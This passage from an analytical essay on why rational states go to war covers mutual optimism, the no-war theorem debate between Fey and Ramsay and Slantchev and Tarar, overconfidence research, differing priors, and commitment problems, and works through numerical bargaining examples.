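Their hotline gives the holder a veto over war, which a real telephone line would not. Suppose instead that the holder can call once after a refusal, but the challenger can reject that offer too and attack. If everyone expects the call, a weak challenger has a reason to refuse the first offer and wait for a better one, so a refusal no longer proves strength. If the two kinds of challenger are equally likely and there is no penalty for waiting, one consistent outcome is that every challenger refuses the first offer. The holder learns nothing from the refusal, so it makes its risky offer of 0.15 in the call instead,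 and war follows if the challenger is strong.

Fey and Ramsay also objected that the holder is no longer optimistic on the eve of war. Slantchev and Tarar answer with the example of three kinds of challenger, with chances of winning of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, in which the holder would still gamble after a first refusal. Whether this holder is still optimistic depends on how optimism is defined. If the two stronger kinds are equally likely, the holder puts its own chance of winning at about 0.38. Adding the strongest challenger's 0.75 gives about 1.13, which is below 1.2, so some divisions are still better for both sides than war.

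The example also works in the stricter sense with different numbers. Suppose the holder starts by giving the strongest kind of challenger a probability of 5% and the middle kind 40%. After the first refusal, it puts its own chance of winning at 0.47. The two sides' estimates then add up to 1.22, and no division satisfies both. The holder would now offer 0.40, and the strongest challenger would refuse again. The holder would learn which kind it faces only from this second refusal.

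The two camps also disagree about how much the gamble depends on who makes the offers. Fey and Ramsay cite a model by Bahar Leventoğlu and Tarar in which both sides have bargaining power and patient states can avoid the gamble. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the model has several equilibria, and only some of them avoid the gamble. In their view, private information can lead to the gamble but does not always do so.

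### When either side can attack

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) call their earlier setting a thought experiment that they never meant to be realistic. They then let either government start a war alone, where previously both had to agree to fight. The peaceful alternative is a fixed division of half each. They call a state optimistic if, based only on its own information, it expects more from war than from that division.

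A government in this position should notice that its decision matters only if the rival is not attacking, since otherwise there will be war anyway. In the example of the two armies, a rival that holds back is probably weak. A strong state attacks because it would beat a weak rival nine times in ten, while a weak state does not attack. War now breaks out in three cases out of four, although the same beliefs led to certain peace when both sides had to agree to fight. Only one of those three cases involves two optimists.

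Fey and Ramsay's own example has three equally likely kinds of state, which they explain with a new weapon such as poison gas. A state may have gas, only gas masks, or neither. The table gives the chance that the state in each row wins.

| | Against gas | Against masks | Against neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| State with masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
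| State with neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

If war costs each side 0.05, a state with gas and a state with masks both expect about 0.52 from war, so both are optimistic. In the unique equilibrium, only states with gas attack. A state with masks holds back because a rival that isn't attacking has no gas, and masks give no advantage against such a rival. Two states with masks therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic. A state with gas attacks a state with neither gas nor masks, even though the second state is pessimistic. Mutual optimism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for war in this example.

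The peace between two states with masks is also fragile. Suppose one of them learns everything about the other, and the other knows this. The informed state would never attack a rival with masks, since it would win at most half the time. Its restraint is no longer evidence that it lacks gas, so the uninformed state goes back to its average of 0.57 and attacks. Fey and Ramsay report as a general result that war must follow if one of two mutually optimistic states gets full information.

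War can begin even when both states expect less from war than from peace. Suppose each state has a one-in-three chance of a hidden weakness. A sound state beats a weak one with probability 0.65, two states of the same kind have even odds, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. A sound state then expects 0.45 from war and a weak one 0.30, so both prefer the 0.50 they get from peace. But if each expects every sound rival to attack, a sound state's own decision matters only when its rival is weak. War against a weak rival is worth 0.55, so the sound state attacks too. War then breaks out unless both states are weak, so its probability is 8/9.

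The model in this example also has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, and every kind of state does better in it. The war happens because each side expects the other to attack, so it resembles a panic more than a misjudgement of strength.

Fey and Ramsay prove two general results about settings where either side can attack, covering equilibria in which no government chooses at random. First, the chance of war is above zero in every equilibrium if and only if at least one type of either state would be optimistic. Second, in any equilibrium that includes war, some wars occur without mutual optimism. They compare this to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are there, but one student is enough to switch it on.

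The fixed division makes this a weaker test of Blainey's account, which is about bargaining, where a pessimistic state makes concessions. The state with neither gas nor masks would give up some of its half to avoid an attack, but it cannot do so under the rules. Fey and Ramsay therefore also study models in which the two sides negotiate.

### What counts as optimism

A bargaining model has no fixed peaceful share against which to measure optimism, so Fey and Ramsay use Wittman's test, by which mutual optimism exists when the two sides' expectations leave no division that both prefer to war. Slantchev and Tarar had called the holder optimistic when it was confident enough to make the low offer. Fey and Ramsay object that this links optimism to war by definition, because the threshold for optimism is the point at which the holder starts to risk war. They have a good case, since some holders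 that Slantchev and Tarar count as optimistic are not optimistic enough to rule out a deal by Wittman's test.

Another objection is that the challenger in that model knows the exact odds, so it is well informed rather than optimistic. Fey and Ramsay add a very small chance that the holder is slightly stronger or weaker than the challenger assumes. War and mutual optimism then no longer coincide exactly, because a weak challenger sometimes refuses and fights. But the chance of this falls to zero as the added uncertainty does. Slantchev and Tarar's "if and only if" is therefore too strong, though their account of how war happens remains nearly accurate when the challenger knows almost everything.

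Fey and Ramsay then let both sides be uncertain to the same degree. Their model covers the example of the two armies if one state makes a final offer and a refusal leads to war. By Wittman's test, mutual optimism exists only when both armies are strong. In every equilibrium, however, a strong state refuses any offer it gets, even from a weak one. The weak state could ensure peace only by asking for no more than 0.15. It does better to ask for about 0.55, which a weak rival would accept, and risk war with a strong one. The table compares the three sets of rules for the same armies, odds and costs.

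| Rules | Both armies strong (mutual optimism) | One strong, one weak (no mutual optimism) |
|---|---|---|
| War needs both sides, and either can settle at half each | Peace | Peace |
| Either side can attack, and otherwise each keeps half | War | War |
| One side makes a final offer | War | War if the strong state receives the offer |

Nobody in the exchange disputes the mathematics of the no-war theorem or denies that private information can lead rational states into war. Fey and Ramsay said in 2007 that they were not calling such information unimportant. The theorem refutes the simplest version of the mutual optimism story, in which two governments with a common prior see each other's readiness to fight, could have peace on known terms, and still both expect to gain from war. Any rational account has to add something, such as a gamble on a low offer, a risky signal, or the ability to attack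 without the other side's consent.

The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Slantchev and Tarar treat the risk-return trade-off as the way mutual optimism causes war, while Fey and Ramsay treat it as a separate cause. The first description fits if optimism means enough confidence to gamble, but if it means beliefs that leave no acceptable division, the gamble can cause wars even without optimism. The two sides also define consent differently. Slantchev and Tarar say that war in the final-offer model is a mutual act because the holder could have secured peace with a generous offer. For Fey and Ramsay, a government consents to a war only if it still prefers fighting when the war begins. The first meaning is closer to real crises, in which a large enough concession can usually secure peace and the attacker helps to determine how large it must be.

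The choice of definition also affects what a historian should look for. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) reach milder conclusions than in their earlier papers. They say that wars may begin when both sides, one side or neither is optimistic, and that one-sided optimism is the more important marker. If so, evidence that both governments expected to win would not be enough to show that their shared confidence caused the war.

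### Not knowing what the rival believes

In all of these models, a government is uncertain about the military balance. *What the Enemy Knows*, a paper in the British Journal of Political Science, instead examines uncertainty about what the rival believes. This uncertainty can lead to war even when both governments know the true odds, as a small example shows.

Suppose the holder's defences are equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. The challenger's chance of winning a war is 0.4 if they are sound and 0.7 if they are flawed, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The holder knows whether its defences are flawed. There is a 20% chance that the challenger's spies have found out, and the holder cannot tell whether they have. Each government gives a mediator a sealed figure, which is the most the holder will concede or the least the challenger will accept. If the holder's figure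 is at least as high as the challenger's, they settle at the holder's figure. Otherwise they fight.

A challenger whose spies have failed puts its chance of winning at 0.55 and will accept 0.45. A challenger that knows the holder's defences are flawed will accept nothing below 0.60. A holder with flawed defences could guarantee peace by conceding 0.60, but would keep only 0.40. If it concedes 0.45, it keeps 0.55 when the challenger is ignorant and gets 0.20 from war when the challenger knows of the flaw. That averages 0.48, so it concedes 0.45. A holder with sound defences also does best by conceding 0.45.

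If the defences are flawed and the spies have succeeded, the result is war. Both governments know that the challenger's chance of winning is 0.7, and if each had known that the other knew, they could have settled anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80. Announcing that it knows about the flaw wouldn't help the challenger, because an ignorant challenger could bluff, and offering proof might expose its spies.

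## The case that misjudgement, not secrecy, divides the two sides

In the dice game, Bob's wish to bet is bad news for Alice because he has seen a number that she hasn't. She would learn much less from it if she thought he had misread his dice. Slantchev and Tarar similarly describe a leader who is sure his army is stronger and thinks his rival cannot see it. Her willingness to fight does not change his mind, and he may be glad to prove her wrong by fighting. If she thinks the same of him, they can go to war without either having a secret. On this view, leaders often have much the same facts and read them differently, though its supporters disagree about why.

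### Overconfidence

In his 2004 book *Overconfidence and War*, the political scientist Dominic Johnson blames what psychologists call positive illusions, the tendency of most mentally healthy people to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their safety from harm. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a later article he co-wrote, adds that groups, organisations and states seem to make the bias worse.

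A moderate bias on each side is enough to prevent a deal. Suppose two governments have the same facts, which give the challenger a 0.60 chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.10. Each government overrates its own chance by 0.15. The challenger puts its chance at 0.75 and refuses any share below 0.65. The holder thinks the challenger has only a 0.45 chance, so it will concede no more than 0.55.

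Johnson and his colleagues tested the link between confidence and attack in a 2006 experiment, *Overconfidence in Wargames*. Two hundred volunteers played a computer game as leaders of invented countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, they each predicted their final rank, from 1st to 200th. Accurate predictions would have averaged 100.5, but the players on average expected to do clearly better. Those with higher expectations were more likely to attack, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Players with more testosterone also had higher expectations, but this did not hold within either sex, so the hormone may only be a marker for some other difference between men and women.

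In the experiment, overconfident players were more likely to attack, but this does not show that overconfidence caused the attacks, because the researchers did not control how confident each player was. A combative person might both expect to win and enjoy attacking. The players were not statesmen and risked far less than a real leader does. They ranked themselves against strangers, whereas a government has staff to assess its rival's strength. The experiment also did not compare players who had secrets with players who had none, so it can't show whether misjudgement or secrecy matters more.

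Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) later asked people how they would respond to invented international crises, including a hostage-taking and a coup. People who were more confident that their chosen policy would work chose more aggressive policies. Here too the order of cause and effect is uncertain, since people who have decided to attack may then convince themselves that the attack will succeed.

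Overconfidence may survive competition between states even if it is very harmful. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a computer simulation in which overconfident states came to predominate, partly because states with accurate judgement passed up fights that they would probably have won. The result depends on the rules of the simulation, but it shows that a bias can be an advantage. Sincere overconfidence may also make a leader more convincing. "You can't fake it. You have to believe it," President George W. Bush said in 2006, in a remark that Johnson and colleagues quote at the head of their 2012 article.

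### The same facts and different theories of war

Jonathan Kirshner, a political scientist, thinks leaders can disagree without being biased. In *Classical Realism in World Politics*, Kirshner (2023) restates a criticism of Fearon that he first made in 2000. He rejects as utterly implausible Fearon's assumption that rational people with identical information reach the same estimate, because thoughtful and dispassionate experts routinely look at the same rich evidence and expect very different things.

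Kirshner traces Fearon's assumption to the macroeconomic theory of rational expectations, in which everyone knows roughly the correct model of how the economy works. Nobody has such a model of war. Anyone can work out that two dice will add up to five in 4 cases out of 36, but no similar calculation gives the chance that an air campaign will break an army. Leaders, whom Kirshner calls "rational muddlers", have to guess, and they base their guesses on different theories of how wars go.

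Suppose a rich state with a slow army faces a poorer state with a fast one, and each knows exactly how many tanks and aircraft the other has. The rich state's generals believe that industry decides wars, and put their chance of winning at 0.70. The poorer state's generals believe that a fast first blow decides them, and put theirs at 0.65. The estimates add up to 1.35, which rules out a deal if war costs each side 0.10. Neither state could narrow the disagreement by revealing more about its forces, because neither doubts the count.

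Kirshner goes too far in concluding that the rationalist approach cannot work at all if competing theories persist. Wittman's test compares the two sides' estimates and works the same way wherever those estimates come from, and a commitment problem can cause war even between states that agree about everything. Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that each side tends to pick the theory that gives it better odds. If the generals in the example swapped theories, the rich state would put its chance of winning at 0.35 and the poorer one at 0.30, and both would be too pessimistic to fight.

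### Different priors and slow evidence

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) formally model this kind of disagreement by dropping the common prior. Their two nations start with different beliefs about which would win a war fought to a decisive end, as they explain in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006).

Such a difference can last through several wars that both sides observe. In a simple example, two analysts, one for each government, estimate how often an attacker with better missiles beats a larger army. Neither has seen such a war. The challenger's analyst starts at 0.80, as confident as if she had seen the attacker win 8 times out of 10, and the holder's analyst starts at 0.20, as if he had seen it win 2 times out of 10. They then observe the same wars and add each result to their tallies. If the attacker wins two of the first four,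 her estimate falls to 10/14, or 0.71, and his rises to 4/14, or 0.29.

Both analysts add the same victories and defeats, so the difference between their estimates depends only on how many wars they have seen. After n wars, the difference is 6 / (10 + n).

| Comparable wars both have seen | Difference between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

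If war costs each side 0.10, a deal becomes possible only when the difference falls below 0.20, which takes 21 wars. At one comparable war every ten years, that is about two centuries. If each war is only half relevant to the next, because weapons and terrain have changed, the analysts need more than 40 wars. Analysts whose first guesses carried half as much weight would still need more than 10. The example also assumes both agree on which wars are comparable. If one thinks missiles won a war and the other blames the loser's bad training, it may not bring them closer at all.

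Fighting each other provides evidence much faster, since battles may be only weeks apart. In Smith and Stam's model, a dispute is less likely to lead to fighting if the previous war was long than if it was short. If fighting breaks out again, it is likely to be shorter when the previous war was longer and more costly. The Second World War counts against both predictions, since it followed a long and costly war and lasted even longer, but one case can't refute a claim about likelihoods.

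Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that explaining war by differing priors comes close to saying that nations fight because they like to. They argue that if the differences come from education, culture or experience, they are differences in information, which a model with a common prior can handle. If the differences don't come from these sources, Fey and Ramsay ask what they are.

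They illustrate this with six equally likely scenarios for a war. State A beats state B only in the first two, and the second is the true one. A's experts, because of their training and history, can narrow the possibilities to the second and the sixth, so A puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B's experts can narrow them to the second, the fifth and the sixth, so B puts A's chance at 1/3. Then both watch a foreign war that rules out the sixth scenario. A is now certain that it would win, while B puts A's chance at 1/2. The news has increased their disagreement from 1/6 to 1/2, although both started from the same prior and reasoned perfectly.

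The example shows that disagreement over shared news does not prove that priors differ. But A and B would agree if they pooled everything their experts knew, whereas the two missile analysts have no more information to share. In practice the two cases may be hard to tell apart, because a general can't pass on a lifetime of training during a negotiation.

### Which errors let war back in

Fey and Ramsay's no-war theorem holds that mutual optimism cannot cause a war that either side could stop by settling. They extend it to some leaders who reason badly, including those who ignore bad news and those too busy to draw conclusions from what they have not heard.

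An example adapted from theirs, with seven equally likely situations, shows the extent of this. In three, the challenger's army is sound and would certainly win. In two, its supplies have a hidden flaw, and in the other two, its guns do. With either flaw, it would certainly lose. War happens only if both governments stand firm, and it costs each side 0.05. Either government can instead choose a settlement that gives each side half. The holder knows only these odds, so it puts its own chance of winning at 4/7, or 0.57.

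Suppose first that a single inspector tells the challenger's leader if the army is sound and otherwise says nothing. A careful leader would take silence as bad news, but an inattentive one ignores it and still believes he has his original 3/7 (0.43) chance of winning, even when his army is sure to lose. That chance is too low for him to fight rather than take half, so he stands firm only after a good report. The holder can therefore infer that a challenger who stands firm has a sound army, which it will not fight, so there is no war.

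Now suppose that one inspector checks the supplies and another checks the guns, and each reports only if all is well. When the guns are flawed, the leader hears that the supplies are fine and does not wonder why the other inspector is silent. He rules out a supply flaw, which leaves three situations in which he wins and two in which he loses, so he puts his chance of winning at 0.60. When the supplies are flawed, he hears only that the guns are fine, makes the same mistake and again gets 0.60. When the army is sound, he hears both reports and is certain of winning.

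The challenger therefore always stands firm, and his readiness to fight gives the holder no information. War is worth 0.52 to the holder, more than half, so it stands firm too. They always fight, although the challenger is certain to lose in four cases out of seven.

The first leader's error does no harm because, when he misses the news, he relies on an average that includes all the bad cases. The second leader always has some good news, so he never considers all the bad cases together. Fey and Ramsay's condition for peace is that the sets of situations a leader may think possible are nested, meaning that for any two of them, either one contains the other or they have nothing in common. The second leader does not meet this condition because his two partial reports leave him with overlapping sets, neither of which contains the other.

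War can also become possible again if a leader rules out the truth, for example by being certain that a weapon works when it does not. Differing priors are another way of describing the same errors. For any model in which leaders share a prior but reason badly, Fey and Ramsay construct one in which leaders reason perfectly from different priors and make the same choices, and vice versa. Fey and Ramsay prefer to describe the leaders as reasoning badly because this explains why they disagree.

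### The errors officials make

The theorem therefore tolerates some bad reasoning, but not certainty about something false, which rules out the truth. The people who advise real leaders seem to make this error. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate, and were especially prone to false positives, that is, to accepting claims that are false.

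This kind of overconfidence means being too sure, which is different from thinking too well of one's own side, since an official can be too sure that his country would lose. But it enlarges disagreements that already exist. If each side's evidence gives it a 0.55 chance of winning and war costs each 0.10, they can settle. If each side puts its chance at 0.80 on the same evidence, they can't.

Lindley and Schildkraut find that the states that started wars in their data won more than 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. They assume that states start wars planning to win, and conclude that miscalculation has become more common. The figures don't prove this, because a state may rationally fight with a one-in-three chance of winning if the stakes are high and peace is bad enough. The fall in the success rate also doesn't show whether the attackers misread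 known facts or didn't know facts their opponents kept secret.

If misjudgement is the main problem, disclosing secrets will do little to prevent war, and better reasoning about known facts will do more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions supports the claim about reasoning. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, some of his experts did worse than random guessing and others modestly better, and the difference was due to their style of thinking rather than access to classified information. One group tended to apply a single analytical tool to many subjects, much as a government might apply one theory to every war.

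Reasoning may also be easy to improve. Two minutes of training significantly improved the NATO officials' judgements, though correcting test answers is easier than changing the mind of a cabinet that has already decided on war. A government can correct its own estimates, with trained staff or AI, without revealing military secrets. Its rival may not need to do the same, since a correction by one side can be enough to make a deal possible.

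Most real disagreements probably mix secrets and misjudgement. Suppose the two estimates add up to 1.35 and war costs each side 0.10, so a deal is possible only if the total is 1.20 or less. If secrets account for 0.10 of the excess over 1 and misjudgement for 0.25, full disclosure lowers the total only to 1.25. Removing the misjudgement instead lowers it to 1.10, and the two sides can settle without revealing their secrets.

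## The case that states fight because promises cannot bind

Two rational governments that have the same information and agree on every probability could still go to war because one of them cannot bind itself to keep a deal. This is Fearon's commitment problem. To isolate it, Powell studies models in which governments have no private information.

### A rival that will soon be stronger

Suppose the holder and the challenger dispute a good that is worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow, such as the revenue of a province. The holder is the declining state. It would win a war today with probability 0.7. That war would decide who gets the good in both periods and would cost the holder 0.2, so fighting now is worth

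0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

If the two sides stay at peace, the challenger can concede at most the whole good today, which is worth 1 to the holder. Tomorrow the challenger will be stronger and will make the final offer. A war tomorrow would cost the holder 0.1.

If the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.9, a war tomorrow is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the holder, who will then accept an offer of nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the holder, less than a war today, so the holder attacks now. If the challenger's chance rises only to 0.5, a war tomorrow is worth 0.4 to the holder, and the challenger has to concede that much. Peace can then be worth up to 1.4 to the holder, more than a war today, so the two sides settle.

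| Challenger's chance of winning tomorrow | What the holder gets tomorrow | Most that peace is worth to the holder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Holder is indifferent |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | War |

Both sides would be better off avoiding the wars in the last two rows. If war costs the challenger as much as it costs the holder, fighting today is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the challenger. A deal that gave the holder 0.7 in each period would be worth 1.4 to the holder and 0.6 to the challenger, so both would prefer it to war. The challenger would sign it today, but the holder knows that by tomorrow the challenger could demand nearly everything.

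For the general condition, let p1 be the challenger's chance of winning today and p2 its chance tomorrow. Let C be the holder's cost of a war today and c its cost of a war tomorrow. The holder attacks when

2(1 − p1) − C > 1 + (1 − p2 − c), or equivalently p2 − p1 > p1 + (C − c).

The left side of the second inequality is the shift in power. On the right, p1 appears because the challenger can make up for its future strength by giving up today's good, and the stronger it is today, the more it gives up. C − c is the extra cost of fighting now instead of later. In the example, the right side is 0.3 + 0.1, so the shift has to exceed 0.4.

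This threshold assumes that the challenger makes the final offer tomorrow. Suppose the holder could make it, and that a war tomorrow would also cost the challenger 0.1. The challenger would then settle for p2 − 0.1, and the holder would attack today only if p2 were above 0.9. Powell gives a condition under which war follows however the two sides bargain. Let R be what the rising state can secure by fighting now, R′ what it can secure by fighting in the next period, D what the declining state can secure by fighting now, and B the value of everything in dispute. War follows if

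R′ − R > B − (R + D).

The right side is what the two states together save by not fighting. War therefore occurs when the rising state's strength grows by more than this saving from one period to the next. In the example, the saving is 2 − (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.4.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the good lasts for three periods and is worth 1 in each, and war reduces the holder's payoff by 0.1 for each period it settles. If the challenger's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 after the first period, the holder gets 1.8 from fighting and at most 1 from peace, so it fights. If the chance rises to 0.45 after the first period and 0.9 after the second, the challenger can avoid war by leaving the holder 0.9 in each of the first two periods, which matches the 1.8 from fighting. The challenger ends up just as strong, but it has two periods instead of one in which to compensate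 the holder.

### Preventive war

This is the logic of preventive war. Fearon argues that the holder attacks to escape the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the challenger to attack. Had Iraq gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia after 1990, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard. The holder need not think the challenger greedy or dishonest, since any government in the challenger's place would be tempted to use its new strength. Agreement about relative power does not prevent such a war. In fact, a holder that failed to foresee the challenger's rise would have accepted a good share today and stayed at peace.

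The challenger may be able to prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength. If it could limit its chance of winning tomorrow to 0.6, the holder would have no reason to attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped, at the start of the crisis, that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to risk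 war, and that private information probably also contributed.

### Pre-emptive war

Fearon explains pre-emptive war with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking a promise.

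States face the same problem if attacking first improves their odds enough. In the one-period dispute, the challenger wins with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, so the bargaining range is 0.5–0.7. If the challenger's chance is instead 0.65 when it strikes first and 0.55 when the holder does, the range shrinks to 0.55–0.65. If the two chances are 0.75 and 0.45, the challenger will attack unless it has at least 0.65, and the holder will attack if the challenger has more than 0.55, so no division keeps both from attacking. This happens whenever the difference between the two chances is larger than the combined costs of war. Both states would still prefer many divisions to war, but neither can make a binding promise not to strike first.

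Powell points out that this too is a shift in power. A government that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its position gets worse while it negotiates.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing and miscalculation more dangerous. An advantage to attackers doesn't always have this effect. If new weapons make wars more decisive without favouring whoever moves first, states that care mainly about survival may become less willing to fight.

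### Bargaining over a source of power

Some concessions make the state that receives them stronger. The standard example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. Suppose the challenger in the two-period dispute has only 0.1 in each period. Fighting is worth 0.4 to it, so it will attack unless the holder cedes some land. The only land the holder could cede includes a mountain pass, and owning the pass would raise the challenger's chance of winning tomorrow from 0.3 to 0.9. If the holder cedes it, it keeps at most 0.9 today and gets nothing tomorrow. Fighting is worth 1.2 to the holder, so it prefers to fight. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave the challenger 0.3 in each period, but the challenger can't credibly promise not to demand more once it has the pass.

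In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks that Stalin's inability to make a binding promise not to do so may have helped cause the Winter War, which both sides clearly wanted to avoid, though he adds that private information also hindered a settlement.

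Land does not always create this problem. Fearon later proved that the two sides never fight if they can divide it finely and each small piece adds only a little strength. The stronger side asks for slightly more each time, and the weaker side is never better off resisting. Powell shows that this result holds only if strength does not jump suddenly at a pass, ridge or river.

### How large the shift must be

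If war permanently destroys a share d of the good, and both states care almost as much about the distant future as about today, then in Powell's results the shift in the chance of winning must exceed d / (1 − d) for all three kinds of war. This threshold is about 0.11 for a war that destroys a tenth of the good and 0.25 for one that destroys a fifth. For preventive war and war over land, this assumes that the state losing strength makes the offers.

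If the rising state makes the offers, much smaller shifts can lead to war. In Fearon's model of preventive war the good recurs forever, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before. The declining state attacks when

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is its cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10, and war costs the declining state 2. A rise in its rival's chance of winning from 0.30 to just 0.36 is enough.

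It is unclear whether shifts in power that exceed the full saving from peace are common. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that such large shifts may seem implausible, because a declining state can usually offset part of its decline by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical support he could find came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power try to lock in their policies. He grants that this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, where power does not depend on a few seats in a legislature.

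Peace can also fail without any shift in power, because arming is expensive. Suppose two equally matched states must each spend 0.12 of the total good every year to deter the other, leaving 0.76 for them to consume between them. A war that destroyed 0.2 would leave 0.8 to the winner, who would no longer need an army. If both states care enough about the future, at least one of them does better by attacking. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

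### Wars that last for years

Powell's main objection to the private-information explanation is that it accounts poorly for long wars, since fighting should soon settle a disagreement about strength. Most wars between states were short enough to fit the explanation. The 78 he counts between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. But of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cites Fearon's judgement that after a few years the fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. In Sri Lanka, for instance, both sides seemed to keep fighting in the hope of winning through luck and effort, and it is hard to believe that either had private information that gave it confidence.

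Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, reaches a similar view from nine case studies and statistics on two centuries of interstate wars. He argues that leaders who expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly low casualties, which makes a settlement possible.

A commitment problem does not go away when the two sides learn more. Rebels may be strong only temporarily, and a government that will recover its strength after a peace agreement cannot credibly promise to honour the agreement then. The rebels therefore have reason to keep fighting even if both sides agree about the odds of winning.

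Learning about a rival can even bring war closer. In the usual models of private information, a government that knew exactly what its rival required would always concede it. Powell thinks this gives a nonsensical account of 1939. The more Britain learned about Hitler, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way "of accommodating him". Powell accepts that Hitler's doubts about British resolve may explain why the war came in 1939 rather than a few years later. But those doubts explain little by the summer of 1940, when Germany was attacking Britain because it was standing firm.

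One reply to the argument from long wars is that resolve and staying power take a long time to learn. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) supports this for staying power but not for resolve. In its model, a government makes repeated offers to a rebel group while the two sides fight. If the government is unsure only of the group's resolve, meaning how much loss it can bear, the war is short. In the paper's example, it lasts at most three months with monthly offers and about three days with daily offers. The government cannot commit to holding its offer after a refusal, so even a group with little resolve waits for a better one, and the government might as well make it almost at once.

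If only the group knows whether the army can defeat it at all, the war can last for years. In one modeled case, there is a 75% chance that the group is weak, meaning it would survive for three years on average, and a 25% chance that the army can never defeat it. Wars then last 3.4 years on average and 8.7 years at most. The government learns slowly from the group's survival because weak groups often survive too. If it learned only from survival, three years of fighting would lower the probability that the group is weak from 75% to about 52%. Private information can therefore explain much longer wars than Powell suggests, though with these numbers it cannot explain the 39 civil wars that lasted a decade or more.

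Resolve may also take years to prove if it is something other than a low cost of fighting. Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, assumes that both sides know each other's military strength, but that each has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that it fights for vengeance or national identity and will never compromise. An ordinary combatant can gain by imitating an obstinate one, and each month of costly fighting makes the imitation more believable, until one side gives in. This would help explain why weak states and movements take on much stronger ones. Ramos-Mercado estimates that in a quarter of wars one side had ten times the military capacity of the other. The explanation works only if a few combatants ignore the costs, so it does not rely on rational leaders alone.

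Powell concedes that no theorem rules out long wars over private information, and calls his preference for commitment problems a research "bet". Against that bet, Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that most wars between states, and perhaps a third of civil wars, end in negotiated settlements. If unreliable promises were the only obstacle to peace, a war should end only when one side wins or when something outside it changes, such as a third party offering to enforce a deal. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) model a war that can end without either. Fighting eventually destroys so much that a successful surprise attack is no longer worth making, and the two sides can then trust each other to keep the peace. Fearon replies that this takes strong assumptions about how wars work, and that it cannot explain settlements that combatants seem to have reached because they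 learned something.

Fearon's own model combines the two mechanisms. A government would like to find out whether a rebel group is weak by making it a modest offer. But a weak group that accepts reveals its weakness, and nothing stops the government from cutting the offer afterwards. To make up for that, the first payment would have to be so large that a strong group would also take it and then go back to war, so offers reveal nothing. The government instead makes proposals that it knows the rebels will refuse and fights on, sometimes for years, until their survival convinces it that they are probably strong. Then it makes an offer that either kind of group would accept, and the war ends.

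## What past wars, statistics and experiments show

After the fact, almost any war can be made to fit an explanation based on private information, misjudgement or a promise that nobody could trust. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how each government rated its chances, how far it expected its rival to go, and how it thought their relative strength would change. Governments seldom record such beliefs as probabilities. Documents containing clues to them may stay closed for decades, and leaders who have lost a war have reason to misremember what they expected. Statistical studies therefore use observable conditions in place of beliefs, and laboratory experiments replace governments with volunteers whose information the researcher controls.

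### Why a single war may be unpredictable

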